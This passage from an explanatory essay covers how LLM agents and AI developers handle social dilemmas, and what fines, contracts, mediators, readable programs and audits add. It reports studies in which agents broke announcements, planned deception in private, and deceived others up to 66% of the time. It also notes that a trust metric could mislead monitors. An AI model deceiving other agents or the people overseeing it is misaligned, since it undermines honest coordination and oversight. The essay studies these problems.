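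In the public-goods game, these agents cooperated more as they became more honest. Over the ten rounds, the share of announcements they broke fell from 100% to 8%, and their average payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, which implies that each agent was giving about 2 of its 5 tokens. GPT-5.2's agents became just as honest but ended up giving almost nothing.

All the groups made announcements, so the study can't show whether talk raised or lowered cooperation. Showing that requires a silent comparison group, as in GovSim, where agents did worse without chat. But GovSim's lake is a stag hunt, a game in which talk should help.

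The study's evidence that agents planned to deceive should also be read with some caution. When GPT-5.2 and Llama broke promises in the Diner's Dilemma, they had nearly always described the deviation in their private plans. But the researchers had asked each agent for its private plan and its public message separately, which may have suggested to the agents that the two could differ.

### When different models talk to each other

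Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 a round and they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. It earned even less when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements. It then earned 0.23 with the GPT agents and minus 0.10 with the Claude agents.

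The researchers suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. But in their all-Llama groups, each agent heard the others announce the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one, so Llama may simply favour the cheap dish. Llama agents didn't always lose out either, since two of them playing with three GPT agents came out ahead of the GPT agents.

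When Claude and GPT agents played together, they earned exactly 2 each because they all ordered the expensive dish every time. At first, about 90% of them promised to order the cheap one. The researchers report that by the fourth round, both models were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their average trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. Not every group became honest this quickly. When a single Claude agent spoke first among four GPT agents, it deceived the others 44% of the time over the ten rounds, and the GPT agents deceived others 66% of the time.

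The trust score could mislead someone monitoring these agents. It rose because the agents could now predict one another's choices, but those choices were as bad for the group as before.

### What a shared protocol can do on a commons

In the original four-assistant commons, each assistant does better by taking, whatever the others do. If three assistants truthfully announce that they will hold back, the fourth learns that it can free-ride. If the assistants behaved like the Claude and GPT diners, they would eventually announce that they were all going to take, and each would end at minus 4. These accurate announcements might persuade the users to set up enforcement, but they wouldn't reduce the load on the database.

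A protocol can do more where the database has a known limit and fails only when three or more assistants take. Exactly two taking is then an equilibrium. If two announce that they will take and the others believe them, the two want to follow through and the others want to hold back. But if four assistants all announce "I will take", they have the same problem as the couple choosing between the opera and the fight, so the protocol still needs a draw or a rota to decide who may claim a place.

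The fishing game in the table shows what can go wrong without such a rule. Five agents could each take up to 5 fish, and everyone got nothing if the total exceeded 15. Taking 3 each is an equilibrium, because a single extra fish would ruin everyone's catch. Yet Claude and GPT agents averaged just over 1 fish each and often broke their announcements. Many other divisions of the 15 fish are also equilibria. If the others believe an agent's announcement that it will take 5, they have only 10 left to share, so every agent has a reason to overstate its claim. The agents could communicate but had no agreed quota. A rule of 3 fish each might have helped, since an agent that expected the others to follow it would do best to follow it too.

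Even in a stag hunt, a communication protocol depends on honest messages. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), language-model agents play a stag hunt in which some of them are corrupted. Each in turn publicly reports stag or hare, with a confidence level and a one-sentence reason, and none is told how many of the others are corrupted. In Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, if more than one in eight promises to hunt the stag were false, a hunter who couldn't tell which would do better to hunt rabbits.

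Developers could also tell agents from different companies explicitly what an announcement means. Shi and colleagues leave to future work whether this would stop some models from losing to others. In the Diner's Dilemma it might protect Llama, which could then order the expensive dish whenever it expected the others to. All five diners would understand one another but get 2 each instead of the 3 they could have had.

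## What binding institutions add and where they fail

Honest announcements don't help when agents gain by taking more regardless of what the others announce. Someone has to change the payoff from defecting or remove the option to defect, and the simplest tool is a fine. A fine too small to resolve the dilemma can still turn it into a different game.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an outside authority fines every player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting gains a player 2 if the other cooperates (greed) and 1 if the other defects (fear). A fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. With a fine below 1, both players still defect, and they also pay the fine.

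A fine between 1 and 2, such as the earlier example of 1.5, turns the game into Chicken. At 1.5, two defectors get minus 0.5 each, so a player who expects the other to defect does better to cooperate and get 0. That is still less than the 1 each player got when both defected without the fine.

The same fine has a different effect in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, where greed is 1 and fear is 2.

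| Fine on each defector | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 1 and 2 | Chicken | Stag hunt |
| Above 2 | Cooperation is always best | Cooperation is always best |

In this stag hunt, a player should cooperate if the probability that the other player will cooperate is greater than 2 minus the fine. A fine of 1.1 therefore requires more than 90% confidence in the other player, while a fine of 1.9 requires more than 10%. Under partial enforcement, players still depend on conventions, because they need to trust each other in a stag hunt and to settle who gives way in a game of chicken.

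The original four-assistant commons has no such middle ground. An assistant gains exactly 2 by taking an extra unit, whatever the others do, so a charge of 1.9 per unit changes nothing and a charge of 2.1 ends the overuse.

### Conditional promises and contracts

A player can also change the game by making a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. Suppose A installs a device that carries out this promise automatically, and shows the device to B before either acts. B then gets 3 by cooperating, because the device cooperates too, and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. A can foresee this, and gains by installing the device because both players would otherwise defect and get 1.

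This works only if B is sure that A can't remove the device, and if the device detects what B has really done before it acts. But if both players install one, each device waits for the other, and mutual defection is as consistent with the two promises as mutual cooperation.

Contracts avoid this circle by attaching payments to actions. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts between reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they can still act as they like, but their actions automatically trigger the agreed payments.

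In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. If a contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, a lone defector and the cooperator both end up with −1.5. Each player then does better by 0.5 by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both accept the contract because without it they would both defect and get −2.

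A payment of 1.5 still turns the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 into Chicken, but because the money goes to the victim, a player who cooperates while the other defects now gets 1.5 instead of 0. Neither player ends up worse off than under mutual defection, as one could when the fine went to an authority.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, with five runs of each setting. In one game, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but they get no reward for cleaning it. Contracts in Cleanup could pay up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led agents to the best joint result at all three group sizes, whereas agents that learned separately or could only give one another gifts settled on poor results.

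Agents had more trouble learning good contracts in complicated games. Standard training often failed in Cleanup, because an agent that hasn't learned to respond to a contract can't tell what the contract is worth. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then let them propose their own. With this change, contracts matched or beat a central controller in every complicated game except a two-agent harvesting game, which had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma to solve.

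These results show what contracts can do when they are enforced, since no agent in the experiments could break one. The theory behind the results also assumes that only one agent can propose a contract. That agent can take the entire gain, leaving the others as well off as if they had refused. If several agents can propose, the theory no longer guarantees the best total result.

### Mediators

Another way to avoid the circularity is to let one trusted program act for everyone who delegates to it. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 then has a third option, which is to delegate.

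| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating never gives A a lower payoff than defecting, and it gives A 2 more if B delegates too. A has to trust the mediator but not B.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents instead of fixing its strategy in advance. In a prisoner's dilemma without the mediator, the agents learned to defect almost every time. With the mediator, they delegated to it about 96% of the time, and when both delegated, it cooperated for both about 98% of the time.

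In larger groups, an agent can be tempted to stay out while the mediator contributes for the others. In Ivanov and colleagues' public-goods game, three agents have one unit each, and contributions are doubled and divided equally. If the mediator contributes for any two agents who join, the third gains 4/3 by staying out but only 1 by joining. Ivanov and colleagues calculated that a mediator acting for only two agents should therefore contribute with probability 3/4. The outsider's average gain then falls to 1, the same as if it joined.

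One mediator was trained only to maximise its members' total reward, and another also had to make joining worthwhile. The table shows the average reward as a share of the possible gain.

| Mediator | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximises its members' total | 65% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Also makes joining worthwhile | 89% | 83% | 82% |

With three agents, the second kind of mediator learned to contribute on behalf of a pair 77% of the time, close to the calculated 75%. It gains leverage by withholding cooperation, which also lowers its own members' payoffs. Each member of a pair gets 0.25 under this policy and would get 0.33 if the mediator always contributed.

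The mediator did better when agents committed for longer. In a repeated version with three agents, the mediator that only maximised its members' total reward achieved 15% of the possible reward when agents could withdraw at every step, and 96% when each decision to join lasted ten steps. Ivanov and colleagues chose games whose best joint outcome was obvious, to study incentives alone. A mediator for a real fishery or computer network would also have to work out the best outcome.

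### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, who can't inspect one another's intentions, programs can sometimes read one another's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before it acts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the basic idea to work from the 1980s. One program that solves the prisoner's dilemma follows the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect".

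If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program defects. Neither gains by switching, so this is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Submitting the program is also safe, since it never cooperates with a program that defects.

Requiring the programs to be identical makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one copy makes the other defect against it. Two companies would have to agree on the same text down to the last character.

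A more robust type of program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two such programs meet, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both can find their proofs and cooperate, even though the reasoning looks circular.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines another type of program, which runs the other program and copies its choice. To stop two of them from simulating each other forever, each has a small chance, say 5%, of cooperating without running anything. After about 20 steps on average, one of the simulated programs does so, and every program above it in the chain copies the choice. Against this type, a program that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, while a program that cooperates gets 3.

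The method scales badly to a commons. A program that simulates two opponents starts about two more programs, and each of those starts about two more, so the simulations form a growing tree instead of a chain.

Program equilibrium also leaves players with more than one possible equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the programs can read each other. Open code thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem over which programs to submit. This is an improvement, but companies have reasons to keep code secret, and a user could show one program and then run another.

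### Language models under contracts, sanctions and laws

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these institutions on six language models. The models played four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. Without any institution, all six models defected throughout.

The researchers then tried four changes to the games. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, meet new partners whose histories they could see, delegate to a mediator, or sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. In theory, each can support any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. In practice, contracts and mediators worked best, while the cooperation that came from repetition fell drastically when partners varied.

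Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the models that earned more became more common. This raised the rate of cooperation under the institutions. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so their cooperation didn't depend on generosity that competition might reduce.

Contracts barely helped in the study by Cobben and colleagues, who only described them to the models within a story. Tewolde and colleagues built the payments into the game, which may explain why contracts helped more in their study, since a contract works by changing what a player receives.

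Punishment by fellow players has a weaker record among language models. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) recounts experiments with people in which Fehr and Gächter (2000) found that peer punishment sustains cooperation, and Gürerk and colleagues (2006) found that participants chose to move to groups with sanctions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible. The agents understood the option to punish and used it, but their groups reacted in the opposite way from human groups.

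*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no gain from punishment at any model size tested. Higher contributors received more punishment, whereas a fine on defection needs to punish lower contributors more.

Punishment can also fail if penalties are too low. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed assigned strategies, some of which punished both defectors and agents that failed to punish. When the language model set the penalties, defectors had taken over by the second round of evolution, probably because the penalties were smaller than the gain from defecting. When the researchers set higher penalties, the population moved to cooperative strategies.

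Rehm (2026) went further in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* and let agents write their own rules. Five agents shared a version of GovSim's lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round to survive. They could propose laws as short computer programs, such as a catch limit with a penalty. A checker tested each proposal, the agents voted, and a law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. Rehm tested eight models with five runs each.

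When the lake could feed everyone, 52.5% of groups without laws lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75% of groups with laws. This evidence is only suggestive because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could feed only four, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

The agents could design rules that would have reduced the demand for fish, but they couldn't agree on them. Catch limits made up 47% of all proposals and passed 35% of the time. Laws expelling a member named on the ballot made up 17% and passed 1.6% of the time. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival in the poorest lake to only 15%. A starting treasury of 100 units raised it to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to share the money and kept all five members alive.

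In a further test, Rehm had models vote on two versions of the same expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen in a later crisis. Voters who saw the full code mostly described the expulsion correctly, but they still approved it more often when it lay in the future. So a majority can make a rule binding without fully considering whom it will hurt.

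### Who pays to punish

Taylor raised the problem that each user would rather leave the burden of punishing to others, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the "second-order dilemma." Members of their sanctioning group received extra tokens for rewards and punishments, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Suppose three of the four assistants hold back and the fourth takes an extra unit, so that each of the others loses 2. If stopping the fourth requires giving up 5 in total, no assistant will do it alone, although the three together are losing 6. Each would like the other two to give up the 5 instead.

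This dilemma is easier to solve than the original one. Suppose each of the three pledges a third of the 5, and a collector takes the money only if all three have pledged. If the other two pledge, an assistant that refuses saves 1.67 but loses 2, because the plan fails. If either of the others refuses, its own pledge costs nothing. So each has good reason to pledge even if it doesn't trust the others. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding sites use a version of it.

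Pledging works here because every pledge is necessary. If stopping the taker cost only 3, two assistants could cover it at 1.50 each, and the third might refuse to pledge in the hope that they would. Someone must also hold the pledges and release them honestly, so the users need a small binding institution to pay for the larger one.

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* describes communities that kept the cost of enforcement low by doing much of it themselves. She drew eight design principles from commons that had lasted for generations:

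1. Clear boundaries show what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.
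7. Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Larger systems organise these tasks in nested layers.

In some of the Spanish irrigation systems Elinor Ostrom studied, farmers took turns drawing water. The farmer waiting for water had good reason to watch the one using it, who had reason to make sure nobody started early, so farmers monitored each other in the course of their ordinary work. Small first fines also suit users who have made a mistake or had a bad year, because they show that someone noticed the offence but don't drive the offender out.

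The list describes what successful commons shared but doesn't show that each principle is necessary. It also comes from places where the same families used the same resource for a long time. Software agents fail the first principle if anyone can send unlimited copies, but a program can easily apply some of the others. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a system in which an automatic monitor checks a market for signs of collusion and a controller raises the penalties step by step. That is close to the fifth principle, though the companies may have had no say in the rules.

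### What enforcement presupposes

Fines can only be enforced if someone can be held responsible. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list the technical systems that would connect an agent's actions to somebody who can answer for them. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its registered driver. An agent ID distinguishes one running copy from another and can link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Certification lets others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use.

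The shared database would need at least the first of these before it could charge for overuse, because otherwise one user could spread requests over many accounts. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to play them.

Contracts need reliable information too. A smart contract, a program on a shared public ledger that makes payments when its conditions are met, can verify a transfer on the same ledger but not whether a builder has painted a house. If a promise exists only in an agent's training, the agent's user can escape the promise by shutting the agent down.

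Much of this infrastructure was still missing in 2026. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents and that no technical standard covered every stage at which one agent delegates to another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly concludes that commercial products can identify agents and control their access but do not settle who is legally responsible for the agents' actions.

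Imperfect detection also limits what a fine can achieve. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an authority that catches one defection in ten needs a fine above 20 to deter players who care only about their average result. Cooperators lose nothing if the authority never fines them by mistake. But if it wrongly fines one cooperator in twenty, the fine must exceed 40. A fine of 40 would take an average of 2 a round from each cooperator, leaving them with 1, the same as under mutual defection with no authority, unless the fines are returned to the players.

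Better monitoring would help, but Chan and colleagues warn that identity systems can expose people to attack and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them only when someone needs to seek redress.

Whoever runs a binding institution may also abuse or neglect it. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified.

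An enforcer with no competitors can exploit the players more directly by taking nearly all the benefit of cooperation. Each player gets 3 with enforcement and 1 without it, so the enforcer could charge each of them almost 2 and they would still accept. People outside the agreement can lose as well, since a device that lets fishing companies keep to a quota would also let them keep to a fixed price.

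### Two ways to choose wrongly

If the operator of the database publishes a request limit and each assistant gains by exceeding it, all four exceed it and each ends at minus 4 instead of zero. An assistant that keeps to the limit while the other three exceed it does worst, ending at minus 6.

The opposite mistake is to build access keys where a published limit would have been enough, as it might be if the database failed visibly at a known load. If the keys lowered each user's payoff by 0.5 and had no other drawback, the operator should install them whenever the chance of a real dilemma is above one in eight, since 0.5 is an eighth of 4.

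This calculation favours enforcement too strongly because it leaves out wrongful penalties, lost privacy and the power the operator gains. It also treats both mistakes as equally easy to correct. If a limit fails, the operator soon sees it in the traffic and can add keys. An unnecessary key is harder to notice because the assistants would have behaved well with or without it, and an operator who profits from it may not want to find out.

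When damage is easy to repair, it therefore makes sense to start with a published rule and a meter, and to add penalties if the meter shows that agents break the rule. The meter also helps distinguish greed from fear, because an assistant that takes more after seeing the others hold back is acting from greed. If one collapse would be permanent, the operator can't run this test safely, and it is better to have enforcement ready from the start.

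### The race between AI developers

Competition between AI companies is a hard case because people disagree about which game it is and can't easily experiment to find out. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a race to be first could lead companies to spend less on safety than they would all prefer. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others cut theirs to keep up. They may end up in the same order as before, with riskier systems.

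They call this a collective action problem, but they deliberately loosen the usual definition. Defecting has to pay given what each company expects the others to do, but it need not pay whatever the others do. The definition therefore covers both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which companies defect because they distrust each other.

A company should cooperate, in their model, if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

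Here *p* is the probability that the other company cooperates, *a* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *b* from cooperating alone, *c* from defecting alone and *d* from mutual defection. Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which means a higher *p*. Each of the other four reduces either greed (*c* − *a*), by raising *a* or lowering *c*, or fear (*d* − *b*), by raising *b* or lowering *d*.

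Trust has very different effects in the dilemma and the assurance game. The table below shows what a company gains by cutting safety work, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for the dilemma and the first stag hunt's payoffs for the assurance game.

| Chance that the rival keeps up its safety work | Gain from cutting in the dilemma | Gain from cutting in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
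| 60% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 100% | 2 | −1 |

In the assurance game, raising a company's confidence that others will maintain their safety work from 40% to 60% is enough to make it maintain its own, but in the dilemma the same increase makes cutting safety work slightly more attractive.

The dilemma becomes more likely if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage and its rivals are close behind. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies also interact repeatedly, which can turn a dilemma into something like a stag hunt. But if progress were fast enough, one company might gain such a large lead in a single step that it would no longer worry about future retaliation.

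Whether a company cuts corners also depends on its motives. Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if they sought only profit, but consider this unrealistic because many employees care whether their products harm people. A company that fears an accident with its own system as much as it fears losing the race has little to gain by cutting corners. Its managers might do so anyway if they believed a more reckless rival was about to win.

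Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive. They also compare two self-regulation schemes. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties.

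In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. This resembles a conditional commitment, but no mechanism carries it out automatically, and OpenAI would judge whether the condition had been met. Chan and colleagues suggest that future AI agents might bind their developers more firmly by agreeing not to build systems above some capability level without safeguards, as long as others do the same.

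On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

If the race is an assurance game, such an accord could help a good deal without penalties, because each signatory would prefer to comply once it expected the others to. Independent auditors who published enough of their findings would give each company credible evidence of whether its rivals were keeping up their safety work.

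If the race is a dilemma, the same audits might reassure a company that it could safely get ahead by doing less. They would help only if somebody penalized companies for bad reports. Customers, insurers or courts might do that even though the accord doesn't, and audits would give them evidence they now lack. Any later fines would also require a way to detect violations, which auditors provide, so the accord could be a first step towards enforcement.

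Under either reading, developers that haven't signed remain a problem. If a signatory trusts the other five but fears a rival outside the accord, audits of the six won't remove its reason to hurry. In October, Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". If that body gains the power to inspect and penalise companies, it could change the payoffs for developers inside and outside the accord.
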